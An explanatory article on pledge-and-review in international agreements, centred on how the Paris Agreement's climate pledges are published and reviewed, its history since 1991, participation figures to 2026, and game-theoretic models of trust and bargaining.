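# Public scrutiny of national commitments and trust in international agreements

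## What it means to publish national commitments and have them reviewed

Pledge and review is a form of international cooperation in which each country sets and publishes its own commitment, and others then examine the commitment and the results. A pledge here is a published statement of what a country will do by a given date, whether or not it is legally binding. The best-known example is the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each party submits a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), every five years. Governments also review one another's records on human rights, trade and several other matters, mostly without the power to punish a country that falls short.

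Such systems exist because no authority stands above states, so a government that breaks its word to other governments usually answers only to them. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, treat climate change as an especially hard case. Warming harms almost every country, but each bears the cost of its own emissions cuts, and only a few very large emitters can do much to reduce the harm to themselves by cutting alone. Each therefore has a reason to free ride, or benefit from others' efforts without contributing. High costs strengthen that incentive, because a government that acts when its partners do not is at a disadvantage. So each government has to judge, before the results are in, whether the others will do their part.

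An agreement that no one enforces has to be self-enforcing. Keohane and Oppenheimer borrow a definition with three conditions: no member gains by withdrawing, no member gains by breaking the rules, and both hold without outside enforcement. A convention about which side of the road to drive on meets these conditions easily because nobody wants to be the exception, but a climate agreement does not, because every member would like to do a little less than it promised. Pledge and review relies on the hope that publicity will get members to do more of what they promised.

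### The steps, and what they replace

The cycle starts when a government publishes a target. It later reports what it has done, others review the report, and the government responds to their questions and criticisms. It then makes a new pledge, preferably a stronger one. *Understanding Pledge and Review*, by Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland, divides the reporting and review stages into an input (usually the government's own report), a review, and an output that summarizes the findings and may add recommendations. Unlike a court judgment, the output is not normally binding. The reviewers may be technical specialists who do not represent their governments (expert review) or other governments (peer review), and some systems use both.

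In June 1991, during the talks that produced the UN climate convention, Japan proposed an early version of the whole procedure. Under the Japanese text in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Compilation of Possible Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1991), each country would publish its past performance, its strategies for limiting emissions, and the targets or estimates it expected those strategies to deliver. It would publish these within three months of ratification, with concrete measures for each sector, such as energy, industry and farming. Developing countries could take a year longer. Under the review half of the proposal, which the Committee printed separately, a team of experts from other countries would send questionnaires, carry out surveys on site, consult the government and draft a public report. Japan wanted the team to judge both the implementation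 of the pledge and its "appropriateness". This went further than the Paris rules that governments eventually accepted, which keep reviewers from assessing whether an individual country's pledge is adequate.

The alternative to publishing national commitments for review is to negotiate binding targets. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments bargained over each industrialised country's target and wrote the results into a treaty: 8 per cent below 1990 emissions for the European Union, 6 per cent below for Japan and 8 per cent above for Australia. Some targets changed during the bargaining. According to *A Tale of Two Architectures* (Bodansky, 2011), the United States entered the talks with stabilisation at 1990 levels as its supposed bottom line and agreed to a 7 per cent cut, but never ratified the protocol.

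Bodansky points out that who sets a commitment is a separate matter from whether it is legally binding. The 1992 climate convention, for example, legally required every party to develop and report national policies of its own choosing (Article 4.1), while its common emissions target for rich countries (Article 4.2) was a non-binding aim.

Sanctions, by contrast, penalize the offender. A state that violates World Trade Organization rules can lose trade benefits, and exporters in partner countries often support the retaliation because they want to regain their markets. The UN Security Council can go further, as it did with Iraq in the 1990s, though Keohane and Oppenheimer call this kind of outside enforcement rare. Neither model fits the climate well, because nobody can withhold a stable climate from a free rider, and trade sanctions for climate failures also hurt firms in the country that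 imposes them.

Inspection and review overlap, but they usually start from different evidence. An inspector looks for evidence that the inspected party does not control, which is what verification means. A reviewer typically starts from the government's own account. Of the five non-climate systems that Raiser and colleagues compared, only the International Monetary Fund's relies on its own staff to gather the information. Cost is one reason for relying on governments' accounts. Australia told the 1991 talks that a supranational body able to monitor every relevant activity would be prohibitively expensive, so any treaty would have to rely heavily on national institutions. Australia's own draft still let an international committee send a mission to a country with that country's consent.

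### Keeping a promise and changing course

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Its old coal plants are about to close for commercial reasons, so its forecasters expect emissions of 85 million tonnes in ten years. The government pledges to cut emissions to 90 million by then, and they fall to 85 million as forecast. The country has complied, meaning that its behaviour matches the commitment, whatever the reason. But the commitment and its review had no effect, meaning that they made no difference to what the country would have done without them. Had the government pledged 70 million and reached 75 million, it would have missed its target but emitted 10 million tonnes less than it would have otherwise.

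Trust, by contrast, is one party's belief that another will cooperate if the first does. A neighbour who mistakes the pledge of 90 for a sacrifice may trust the government more than the facts warrant. If the neighbour has seen the forecast, it learns nothing from the pledge about whether the government would make a sacrifice for others.

The example is simplified, but the problem is real, and it also affects negotiated targets. Keohane and Oppenheimer note that Kyoto's 1990 base year let the European Union include emissions-heavy East Germany in its starting figure. Among the first plans for Paris, they found some that were ambitious for the country concerned and others "resembling business-as-usual". A review that compares results with pledges measures compliance, but measuring the pledges' effect requires estimating what would have happened without them, which no one can observe.

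### Four ways in which scrutiny might work

If nobody can punish a government for missing its pledge, publicity has to work in some other way. It might inform other governments, put the government's reputation at stake, help people at home hold it to account, or help governments learn. These mechanisms have different requirements, and a design that suits one can hinder another.

Publishing and reviewing national commitments can inform governments about what others are doing. The standard theory of collective action, as Bodansky summarises it, is that states will do little unless they are confident that others will reciprocate. If this is right, credible information about each country's actions should lead states that were holding back out of distrust to do more. The information has to be accurate, comparable across countries and early enough to act on. Raiser and colleagues expect that NDCs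 will be hard to compare because they differ greatly in kind and many are qualitative or conditional.

Governments must also be willing to adjust, doing more when others do more and less when others do less, and Bodansky doubted that many were. The European Union had started its emissions trading scheme although the United States and China had no national targets. Large developing countries seemed to prefer no deal to one that included negotiated limits on themselves, even if everyone else accepted limits too. The only clear conditional offer he could cite was the EU's promise to deepen its 2020 cut from 20 to 30 per cent as part of a global deal. Keohane and Oppenheimer argue that European domestic politics also left the EU unable to threaten credibly that it would do less. On this evidence, fewer decisions depended on information about what other countries were doing than the theory assumes,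 which limits how much that information matters.

Publishing a commitment can put a government's reputation at stake. Falkner (2016) describes the hope that the Paris Agreement would raise ambition through "naming and shaming", which means publicly criticising those who fall short in order to change their behaviour. This requires a pledge specific enough to show whether it has been missed, outsiders who can detect a miss and will report it, and a government that wants something from the audience. The benefit it seeks may be indirect. In Keohane and Oppenheimer's example, a small state that backs a treaty that matters to the United States and China can expect a more sympathetic hearing when it next asks them for aid. Without transparency, Keohane and Oppenheimer expect "unobserved reneging", with misleading official statements to cover it.

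They also argue that reputation was enough to get governments to write plans in 2015, because a plan took little effort to write and arriving in Paris without one would have been embarrassing. Carrying out a plan is expensive, and they see no reason to assume that the same embarrassment will be enough. A government that does fear embarrassment can also easily avoid it by promising something vague or small.

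Publishing a national commitment can help voters, courts and campaigners put pressure on their own government. Human rights agreements set the precedent: governments often violate them and nobody can enforce them, yet Keohane and Oppenheimer, drawing on earlier research, describe how local groups use them as "hooks" to hold their leaders to norms those leaders have publicly accepted. They expect the success of the Paris Agreement to depend more on this kind of domestic pressure than on its text. Courts can also contribute, and Raiser and colleagues report a legal argument that technical reviews produce objective findings on compliance, which then add to political or legal pressure in other forums.

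This requires organised groups that want the policy and are free to campaign for it. Litigation also requires a law that lets a judge take the pledge into account. Keohane and Oppenheimer also observe that international incentives are redundant where domestic pressure is strong enough by itself. This suggests that a published pledge matters most in countries where supporters of action exist but are not yet winning.

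Publishing and reviewing national commitments can help governments learn. In the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Set of informal papers provided by delegations* (1991), France proposed that each country publish a national strategy, report progress halfway through and revise the strategy at fixed intervals. A scientific committee would give its opinion on the measures. The aim was partly to make governments analyse their options and partly to "draw lessons from experience". Such learning helps only governments that are willing to act but don't know how. It requires detailed reports on what failed as well as what worked, repeated contact, and money for experts. The climate talks provide some evidence of it. According to Raiser and colleagues, reporting requirements have built up states' capacity to compile greenhouse gas inventories, which is a real gain, though a much easier task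 than cutting emissions.

Shaming also makes it harder to learn from a review, because an official who expects public criticism has good reason to write a cautious report. Delegates seem to have shared this concern in 1991. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's (1991) report on the session records that the chairs of the working group on mechanisms thought some form of "non-adversarial" review would probably be appropriate.

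### From Geneva to Paris

Western European governments came to the first climate talks wanting numerical limits on greenhouse gases, like those the Montreal Protocol of 1987 had set for ozone-depleting chemicals. The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union were sceptical, and at a conference in Noordwijk in 1989 they kept any timetable out of the final declaration. In Geneva in June 1991, Japan offered pledge and review as a compromise between the United States, which was refusing commitments, and the industrialised countries that wanted binding ones, according to a history quoted in the All Our Yesterdays blog post *June 23, 1991* (2025). One delegation complained that the idea would do nothing to bring rich and poor countries closer together unless its proponents linked it to commitments.

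The 1992 convention included a version of this approach by requiring countries to adopt and report national policies, alongside a non-binding emissions aim. Three years later, in Berlin, governments took a different approach. India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* reports that they decided to set quantified limits with deadlines for industrialised countries and no new commitments for developing ones. This decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, led to the Kyoto Protocol.

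By Bodansky's count, the countries willing to accept Kyoto's targets produced only about a quarter of global emissions. The United States stayed out, and China and India had no targets. He argues that participation was limited because climate policy affects energy, transport, farming and land use, so governments see it mainly as a domestic matter and resent targets set through international negotiations.

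Governments returned to the alternative in Copenhagen in December 2009. As negotiations for a new treaty were failing, the leaders of more than 25 countries drafted a three-page accord in the closing hours. Each developed country would choose its own target, base year and accounting rules, and developing countries would have even more freedom. Sudan, Venezuela, Bolivia and a few others objected, so the conference could only "take note" of the text. A year later in Cancún, governments brought it into the official UN process, and by early 2011 more than 80 countries had made specific pledges.

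Bodansky thought these pledges clearly inadequate to meet the accord's goal of limiting warming to 2°C. He still defended the approach, arguing that a second Kyoto was unlikely to do better and that countries needed time to learn and to develop "trust in the system". According to the blog, pledge and review was always going to fail, and people knew this in 1991.

American politics pushed in the same direction as Copenhagen. The US government insisted on non-binding pledges for the next agreement, and Duck of Minerva's *Domestic Politics, Climate Change, and International Ambition* (2015) defended that position, arguing that the Senate was unlikely to ratify binding ones. In 2013 the parties to the convention agreed that every state would submit its own plan. By mid-December 2015, 160 submissions covered 187 countries and about 95 per cent of global emissions, compared with a quarter under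 Kyoto. To get that coverage, the governments in Paris left open how to divide the necessary cuts among themselves and set no date for deciding.

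## How the Paris Agreement's pledges and reviews work

The Paris Agreement combines expert review, peer review, an assessment of collective progress every five years, and a committee that follows up on missing documents. Governments wrote the basic duties into the treaty in 2015 and adopted detailed rules in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. The secretariat of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) runs the process and publishes the documents. One aim of the reporting and review, under Article 13 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, is "to build mutual trust and confidence".

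How far each step binds a government depends mostly on whether the treaty uses "shall", which creates a legal duty, or "should", which makes a recommendation. Under Article 4, each party shall "prepare, communicate and maintain" NDCs that it "intends to achieve", and shall pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving them, but no clause obliges it to succeed. A government therefore breaks the treaty if it files no plan, but not if it files one, pursues measures in good faith and still misses its target.

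### The pledge

Each new NDC goes into a public registry. It "will represent a progression" beyond the last one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but only the government has the job of deciding whether it does. Developed countries should set absolute targets for their whole economies, and the treaty encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. A government may also revise its NDC between deadlines to strengthen it. Australia did this in June 2022, according to GIJN's *Reporting Guide to Holding Governments Accountable for Climate Change Pledges*, a handbook for journalists. Its revised target was to cut emissions to 43 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030.

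From its second NDC onward, a country must also supply the information others need to understand its pledge. The UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018) lists seven headings for this information: the starting point, the time frame, the scope, the planning process, the assumptions and methods, why the government considers the pledge fair and ambitious, and how it contributes to the convention's objective. Countries must also keep their accounting methods consistent and explain why they leave out any category of emissions.

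A country has to provide this information only "as applicable" to its NDC, which weakens the requirement. A government that pledges a percentage cut has to give a base year and a number, but one that pledges a set of policies can describe the policies instead. The World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, found in a 2022 study cited in GIJN's guide that about 16 per cent of new and updated NDCs lacked crucial information for quantifying emissions. At that time, the seven headings were only strongly recommended for countries still on their first NDC.

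The imaginary country from the previous section pledged to cut its emissions from 100 million tonnes to 90 million, although coal plant closures would take them to 85 million anyway. Its NDC must state the base year, the 100 million and the 90 million. It must also explain why the government considers the target fair and ambitious, but no reviewer will assess that explanation.

### The report

Every two years, each government files a biennial transparency report. The UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018) requires nearly every country to include an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and removals, compiled with methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the information needed to track progress towards its NDC. Developed countries must also report the money and other support they give to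 developing countries. Reporting on adaptation to climate change is optional, and so is reporting by developing countries on the support they need and receive.

The poorest countries and small island states may choose what to file and when. Other developing countries can claim "flexibility" on particular rules if they lack capacity. For instance, a country that lacks the data to calculate the uncertainty of its main emissions estimates may describe it in words. Each government decides for itself whether it needs flexibility. It has to name the rule, describe the constraint and estimate when it will improve, but reviewers are not allowed to question the claim.

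The secretariat posts the reports online, but they have gaps. GIJN's guide notes that the rules do not require governments to report their fossil fuel subsidies.

### The expert review

Governments and some international organisations nominate the reviewers, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives. The secretariat assembles a team for each report, with one lead reviewer from a developed country and one from a developing country. A team may not review the same country twice in a row. For a country's first report, the team normally visits the country, with its consent, though developing countries that need flexibility may choose a review from a central location.

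Suppose the imaginary country files on the first deadline, 31 December 2024, and its review week starts on 1 September 2025. The secretariat has to agree that date with the government by late May and appoint the team by late June. The team should send its first questions by early August, and the government should try to answer any request within two weeks. At the end of the review week the team hands over its draft findings. It makes "recommendations" where a "shall" rule applies and "encouragements" elsewhere. A draft report follows by early November, the government has a month to comment, and the team finishes in about January 2026.

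By then the country should already have published its next NDC, which was due in February 2025. A government that met that deadline therefore wrote its new pledge before it could learn from the review of its first report. Unless it revises the pledge early, it can first use the review in the NDC due in February 2030.

The reviewers check whether the report follows the rules and consider how far the country has implemented and achieved its NDC. The UNFCCC rules forbid them to make political judgments or to review the "adequacy or appropriateness" of the NDC, the adequacy of the country's domestic policies or the adequacy of its support for others. In the example, they could check the inventory and confirm that emissions had fallen to 85 million tonnes, below the target of 90 million, but they could not say that the target was too easy. If a second country had pledged a demanding 70 million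 and was far from reaching it, they could record the lack of progress but could not call its policies too weak. The second country would look worse after the review, even if it had made the greater effort.

### Questions from other governments

A peer review, officially called the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", follows the expert review. It covers the country's progress on its NDC and any financial support it provides. Every party, including the poorest, has a legal duty to take part.

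An online platform opens three months before a country's review session, and any government may post questions there. The country must make its best efforts to reply in writing at least a month before the session, or two weeks before if it is a developing country that needs the extra time. It then gives a presentation at one of the UN climate meetings and takes further questions. Only governments may ask questions, but registered observers can attend and anyone can watch online. The secretariat publishes the questions, answers and recording within a month.

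This is the only step at which the imaginary country's coal plants might come up. A neighbour could ask what caused the fall to 85 million tonnes and whether the plants would have closed without the pledge. The expert review includes no such question about the pledge's effect. But if the neighbour asked why the target was not 70 million, the government could say the question was outside the session's scope. Even if a question is permitted, the government may answer vaguely, and no official body rules on whether the answer was good enough.

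### The committee and the stocktake

Article 15 of the treaty set up a committee of 12 experts to "facilitate implementation" and "promote compliance". Its rules, in UNFCCC (2018), require it to open a case when a country has not filed an NDC, taken part in the question session, or submitted a mandatory report or certain information on climate finance. A government can also refer itself.

In cases about missing documents, the committee cannot address what the documents contain. It can consider "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between a country's report and the reporting rules only if the country agrees, and in July 2026 it was still working out how to define such inconsistencies. It can hold talks, help a government find money or expertise, recommend an action plan, and issue "findings of fact", for example that a report is missing. It cannot impose penalties. It would never contact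 the imaginary country, because that country filed everything on time.

The last step, the global stocktake, is the only one that considers whether pledges are adequate, and it does so only for all countries together. Governments held the first in 2023 and will complete the second in 2028. Each has a stage for collecting information, a technical assessment and a political discussion of the findings. The outputs must have "no individual Party focus", so governments can conclude that the world's pledges fall short of the agreement's temperature goal without identifying whose pledges are too small. Governments are then supposed to use the result to inform their next NDCs, each in its own way.

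### Who has taken part, and how late

Most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new NDCs. According to C2ES's *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the "Era of Implementation"* (2026), an analysis from an American climate think tank, the committee contacted 171 parties over missing NDCs that year. The Agreement then had 195 parties, so at most about two dozen can have filed on time. Only 64 new NDCs had arrived by 30 September 2025, according to IISD's *Ahead of COP 30 UNFCCC publishes synthesis of 64 NDCs* (2025). They covered about 30 per cent of global emissions, so the secretariat's summary of the new plans, prepared for that year's climate summit, left out most of the emissions it was supposed to describe.

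Countries were more punctual with their reports. The committee's figures imply that about 91 of the 119 countries required to report had done so by early October 2025, nine months after the deadline. By July 2026 the number was 105, and 28 of the poorest countries and small island states had reported voluntarily.

The best official count is the committee's own, in the UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). Newer figures appear in the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, that governments did not adopt. The summit closed on 22 November 2026 without an overarching agreement, as Das (2026) reported in *COP31 ends with no major deal*.

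| Step | Committee, 10 July 2026 | Unadopted draft, 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New NDCs (194 parties) | 149 | 167 |
| First transparency reports | 133 | 140 |
| Expert reviews | 84 | 112 |
| Countries in question sessions | 49 | 80 |

The talks failed for reasons unrelated to these numbers. The numbers fit the trend in the committee's count, with a small discrepancy. The committee expected 37 more countries to face questions in November, which would have brought the total to 86 rather than 80.

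Fewer countries have reached each later stage of the cycle. According to the November figures, 114 countries had yet to face questions about their first report. The June session handled 37 countries, and at that pace the 114 would need more than three further sessions. But the round for the second reports is due to start at the end of 2027, with only one session before then. Lack of money is part of the problem. In July the committee stressed that the expert reviews needed sufficient funding, and it was holding its own consultations online because it could not pay for meetings in person. A government that wants to know whether others are keeping their pledges may therefore have to wait two or three years for a question session about a report that already covered past years when it was filed.

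### The dispute over what an NDC must contain

The treaty never defines what kind of pledge counts as an NDC. In 2018 governments agreed on the information that must accompany one, but not on its "features", the properties of the pledge itself, such as whether it must include a number or cover the whole economy. They noted that the treaty already outlined the features, and they postponed further guidance until 2024. By then, C2ES (2024) observed, governments could draw on a completed stocktake and years of experience with NDCs, and there was greater emphasis on net zero emissions and the 1.5°C limit.

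The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating group that includes China and India, want NDCs to cover more than emissions. According to Third World Network (2025), an advocacy organisation that writes from a developing-country standpoint, the group holds that an NDC can also include adaptation, and the finance and technology that a country needs or will provide. Article 3 of the treaty supports this reading because it describes NDCs as efforts under the articles on adaptation, finance and technology as well as the one on emissions.

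The narrower reading rests on Article 4, which sets out the duty to file an NDC and ties it to "domestic mitigation measures", or efforts to limit emissions. The seven headings also deal mostly with emissions, but the 2018 decision expressly states that they do not prevent a country from including other components.

Emissions targets can be added up and compared, at least roughly, but a plan to protect a coastline cannot be included in that total. If governments agreed that every NDC should contain a numerical target for the whole economy, expert reviewers would have something definite to check. But this would create an expectation that developing countries do something the treaty only encourages them to do. Developing countries also have reason to want finance included, since many of their pledges depend on it.

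Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that governments at COP31 failed to reach consensus on the features of NDCs. Under the convention's draft rules of procedure, the item moves automatically to the next session. Chatterjee and Kung, who write for Third World Network, blame the European Union for the collapse of the wider decision because it insisted on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. Their account of the closed meetings relies on unnamed sources.

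Each government still decides what form its pledge takes. Governments have time to change this before the next NDCs are due in February 2030. Besides the postponed talks on features, they are scheduled to start reviewing the seven headings in 2027 and decide on any changes in 2028.

### Is the review too gentle?

The main complaint against the system is that a country can set an easy target, report on it accurately, answer a few polite questions and finish the round with a clean record. The rules allow this. The experts may not judge the target, the committee may not consider its content, and the stocktake may not single out any country. Pete Betts, a former lead climate negotiator for the UK and the EU, told reporters in 2021 that the climate regime had no penalties, "only naming and shaming". But the officials in charge have been reluctant to name countries. In July 2026 the committee noted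 that 12 countries had an NDC or report outstanding and had never answered its letters. The UNFCCC report does not name them. Members disagreed about whether to do so, as they had in March, and postponed the decision until September.

The registry is public, so outsiders can identify the countries that have not filed. Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) noted that one of the 45 late countries, Oman, had filed since the July meeting. Researchers and campaigners can also call a target weak, but they are easier to dismiss as partisan than a team of government-nominated experts, and they have little to work with if a country doesn't report.

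One argument for the gentle review is that it encourages countries to take part. Governments wrote into the treaty that the review must be "non-intrusive", "non-punitive" and "respectful of national sovereignty". The treaty allows no reservations, so a government cannot stay in and opt out of the review. A government that finds the review intolerable can legally escape it only by leaving, which takes one year's notice once it has been a party for three years. The Kyoto Protocol, whose coverage was narrow, is usually cited as a warning. The Paris Agreement still has 194 parties, and the committee found in July 2026 that all of them had an NDC in force, including those that were late with a new one. However, the United States left despite the gentle review, and nobody knows how many other countries would have left under a stricter one.

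C2ES also argues that the gentle approach gets results. The number of countries without a new NDC fell from 171 to 45 after the committee started writing to them, and C2ES gives the committee much of the credit. The committee may deserve some, but the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) shows that 75 of the new NDCs arrived between October 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the COP30 summit in Brazil. Governments like to arrive at a summit with a plan, and there is no comparison group of countries that received no letter. The improvement is also only in filing, the easiest part of the system to comply with.

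The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Letting experts judge whether a target is adequate would mean rewriting the rules, and some governments might well refuse or leave. The committee could name the 12 countries that had not replied under the existing rules, because it can already issue findings of fact about missing documents. Few governments seem likely to abandon the treaty over the publication of such a list.

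## What game theory predicts

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A model specifies the players, what each knows and can do, and how much each values every possible outcome. The modeller then works out what the players would do if each pursued its own interests. In some models of pledge and review, publicity leads governments to promise more, but in one it changes nothing, and in another it leads them to do less.

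### Free riding in numbers

Suppose that each of ten countries can make an effort, such as closing some coal plants, that costs it 4 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country that acts alone loses 3. If all ten act, each receives 10, pays 4 and gains 6. But a country that stays out while the other nine act gains 9, because it pays nothing. Whatever the others do, making the effort leaves a country 3 worse off than not making it.

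Trust does not solve this problem. A government that is certain the other nine will act is still 3 better off doing nothing. Its calculation changes if its own effort influences the others. For example, if acting brings in four countries that would otherwise have stayed out, it gains 5 and gives up 4. The calculation also changes if breaking a promise would harm it.

Suppose all ten countries have pledged to make the effort. A government that breaks its pledge saves 3 but may get caught, and could then lose goodwill abroad or votes at home. If it cares only about its own payoff, it keeps the pledge only when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is more than 3. With a loss of 10 and a 20 per cent chance, the expected loss is 2, so the government breaks its pledge. If a review raises the chance to 50 per cent, the expected loss is 5 and the government keeps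 its pledge. But if the loss from getting caught is only 2, the government breaks its pledge even when it is certain to get caught.

Review makes a country more likely to be caught missing its target, because reports and questions make a miss harder to hide. It doesn't necessarily make being caught more damaging. An expert finding may be more embarrassing than a campaigner's accusation, but if the reviews show that half of all countries are missing their targets, one more miss does little harm to a country's reputation.

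A government can also protect itself by pledging less. Suppose it gains 2.5 in praise for making a pledge, loses 3 if it keeps the pledge and loses 10 if it is caught breaking it. With a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, it loses 2 on average by breaking the pledge, so it pledges, breaks its word and comes out 0.5 ahead. With a 50 per cent chance, the average loss from breaking the pledge rises to 5. The government would now lose more than the praise is worth whether it kept the pledge or broke it, so it makes none. The review eliminates an empty promise but leaves emissions unchanged. If the praise were worth 3.5, the government would still pledge and would now keep its word. Compliance among the countries that pledge improves in both cases, but the review affects emissions only in the second.

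### When trust is enough

Trust matters more when each side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) develops a theory of how such states can reassure each other. In a simple version with two countries, a trustworthy country gets 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only the other cooperates, 2 if neither does, and 0 if it alone cooperates. An untrustworthy country instead gets 4 from exploiting the other and 3 from mutual cooperation, so it refuses to cooperate whatever it expects the other to do. Neither country can tell which kind it is facing.

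Let *p* be a trustworthy country's confidence that the other country will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 4*p* on average, and refusing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Cooperating is therefore the better choice only if *p* is more than 2/3. Two trustworthy countries that are each 60 per cent sure that the other will cooperate will both refuse, and each will get 2 instead of 4.

A review can help countries cooperate. Suppose a country starts out 50 per cent confident that another is trustworthy, and that trustworthy countries get a clean review 90 per cent of the time and untrustworthy ones 40 per cent. Out of 100 countries of each kind, 90 trustworthy and 40 untrustworthy ones pass, so a country with a clean review is trustworthy with probability 90/130, or about 0.69, which is just enough for cooperation. A more lenient review that passes 70 per cent of untrustworthy countries would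 produce more clean records, but the probability would fall to 90/160, or about 0.56, which is too low for cooperation.

If a country starts with even odds that another is trustworthy, a clean review justifies cooperation only if it is at least twice as likely for a trustworthy country as for an untrustworthy one. If the starting probability is 1/4, a clean review must be at least six times as likely. Both countries need reassurance, because even a trustworthy country will refuse to cooperate if it expects to be exploited.

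Kydd argues that a signal of trustworthiness is convincing if trustworthy countries are willing to make a sacrifice or take a risk to send it and untrustworthy ones are not. By this standard, a clean Paris review is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy country could also easily file a report and meet a target that coal plant closures would have met anyway. A country that narrowly misses a demanding target may have given better evidence of its intentions than one that meets an easy target.

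Kydd also examined how two countries can build trust in steps, starting with a less important issue. Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out the logic in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. If the first issue matters too little, untrustworthy countries will cooperate on it to exploit their partner on the main issue later. If it matters too much, trustworthy countries won't take the risk. In between, only trustworthy countries cooperate, so they can then recognise each other. With the payoffs above and starting confidence of 1/2, the first issue can matter between two-thirds and twice as much as the main one. With confidence of 1/4, the range shrinks to between 29 and 40 per cent. In theory such a range exists however deep the distrust, but Yoder and Haynes found that laboratory subjects cooperated less than the theory predicts.

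### Bargaining over pledges

Bård Harstad's *A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2022) models an earlier stage, when governments decide what to pledge. Every country proposes only its own contribution, and all do so at the same time. The pledges take effect only if every country approves the whole set. If any country objects, they start again after a damaging delay. "Review" here means this decision to accept or reject the pledges, and no one checks afterwards what countries did.

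The procedure may achieve nothing if every country knows exactly how much a delay would harm the others. A country can then pledge slightly less than the others expect, and they will accept because a small loss is better than a delay. Since every country can do this and the others anticipate it, the expected pledges shrink too. In the simplest equilibrium (a set of choices that no country gains by changing alone), each country pledges only what it would have done without an agreement.

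The result is different when governments can't predict each other's patience well. A government's willingness to hold up a deal depends on its press coverage and on what else needs its attention that month. A country that trims its pledge therefore risks an objection from another country. Suppose trimming is worth 1 to it but raises the chance of an objection by 10 percentage points, and a delay would mean a loss of 20. The expected loss is 2, which is more than the gain, so it leaves the pledge alone. Each country gives more weight to the others' interests when their patience is less predictable.

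The same reasoning implies that pledges are larger when there are more countries, because it is more likely that one of them will object. It also implies that pledges are smaller when the same events affect every country's patience, because countries then tend to be willing to delay at the same times. Harstad concludes that the procedure suits climate talks relatively well, since they are slow and involve many dissimilar countries. But his model also allows many other outcomes, and he needs extra assumptions to narrow them down, for instance that governments don't base their choices on what happened in earlier rounds.

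*Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2020) compares pledge and review with Kyoto-style bargaining, in which governments make their concessions conditional on one another's. In Kyoto-style bargaining, each country gives the other members' interests the same weight as its own. Under pledge and review the weight is smaller, and under reasonable conditions less than half.

Suppose again that there are ten countries. Each unit a country cuts, beyond what it would have cut anyway, benefits every other country by 1, and cutting *x* extra units costs the country a net *x*²/2. Under Kyoto-style bargaining, each country cuts 9 extra units, the point at which the last unit costs it as much as the other nine countries gain. If countries give the others' interests a weight of one-third under pledge and review, each cuts only 3 extra units. The comparison changes if countries can stay out.

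| | Kyoto-style | Pledge and review |
|---|---|---|
| **All ten must take part** | | |
| Extra cut per country | 9 | 3 |
| Gain per country | 40.5 | 22.5 |
| **Countries may stay out** | | |
| Members | 3 | 7 |
| Extra cut per member | 2 | 2 |
| Total extra cut | 6 | 14 |
| Gain per member | 2 | 10 |

A Kyoto-style agreement can't keep a fourth member. With four members, each would cut 3 and gain 4.5. A country that left would gain 6, because the remaining three would still cut 2 each and it would cut nothing itself. Under pledge and review, membership requires less of a country, so more countries stay. Harstad's general formula for the number of members is 1 + 2/*w*, where *w* is the weight on the others' interests. The cut per member is the same under both procedures only because of the shape of the cost curve he assumes.

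Kyoto-style bargaining is still better for its members if enough countries will take part whatever it demands of them. Harstad estimates that if pledge and review attracts 195 countries, these committed countries should prefer it if they number 28 or fewer, and the Kyoto approach if they number more. In the 1990s, 37 countries accepted binding targets, but several later dropped out, which could explain the move to pledge and review. The calculation is only an illustration, because it treats all countries as alike and takes the Paris Agreement's near-universal membership as given.

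The advantage of pledge and review also depends on the model. *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements* (Eichner and Schopf, 2021) used a different version of the climate game and also found that the Paris approach attracts more members. But in many of the economies it modelled, the Kyoto approach made some countries better off and none worse off. The role of uncertainty is in doubt too, because *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) found that an approval stage helped even without uncertainty.

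Harstad adds that modest pledges are easier to sustain, because a country gains less by breaking them. High compliance with a treaty may therefore be partly due to its modest requirements.

### When voters are watching

Harstad treats each country as a single player. The political scientist Justin Melnick instead models a leader within each country who wants to be re-elected. In his March 2025 paper, *Global Public Goods Provision, Information Dissemination, and Domestic Politics*, publicity makes leaders do less.

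Leaders in this model differ in competence, meaning how cheaply they can cut emissions or provide some other global benefit. Voters want a competent leader but can judge competence only from results, which also depend on luck. To look competent, every leader therefore does somewhat more than they would on policy grounds alone. For example, a competent leader who would otherwise cut 10 units might cut 12 before an election, and a less competent one might cut 7 instead of 6.

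Now they join an agreement under which each leader reports how much they are willing to do, and an international organisation publishes the reports. If the reports are truthful, voters learn from them which kind of leader they have. Results can no longer change voters' minds, so extra effort wins no votes, and the leaders go back to 10 and 6. Publishing the reports removed a reason to do more, so the pledges are smaller than what the leaders would have done without the agreement, even though no one has hidden anything or broken a promise.

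This outcome depends on honest reports. A less competent leader can improve their chances of re-election by claiming to be competent, but must then make a larger effort. If holding office is valuable enough, the extra effort is worthwhile and such leaders will not report truthfully. Melnick also finds that less competent leaders will join such an agreement only if voters care little about the issue. Wide membership would then be a sign that the issue is unimportant in domestic politics.

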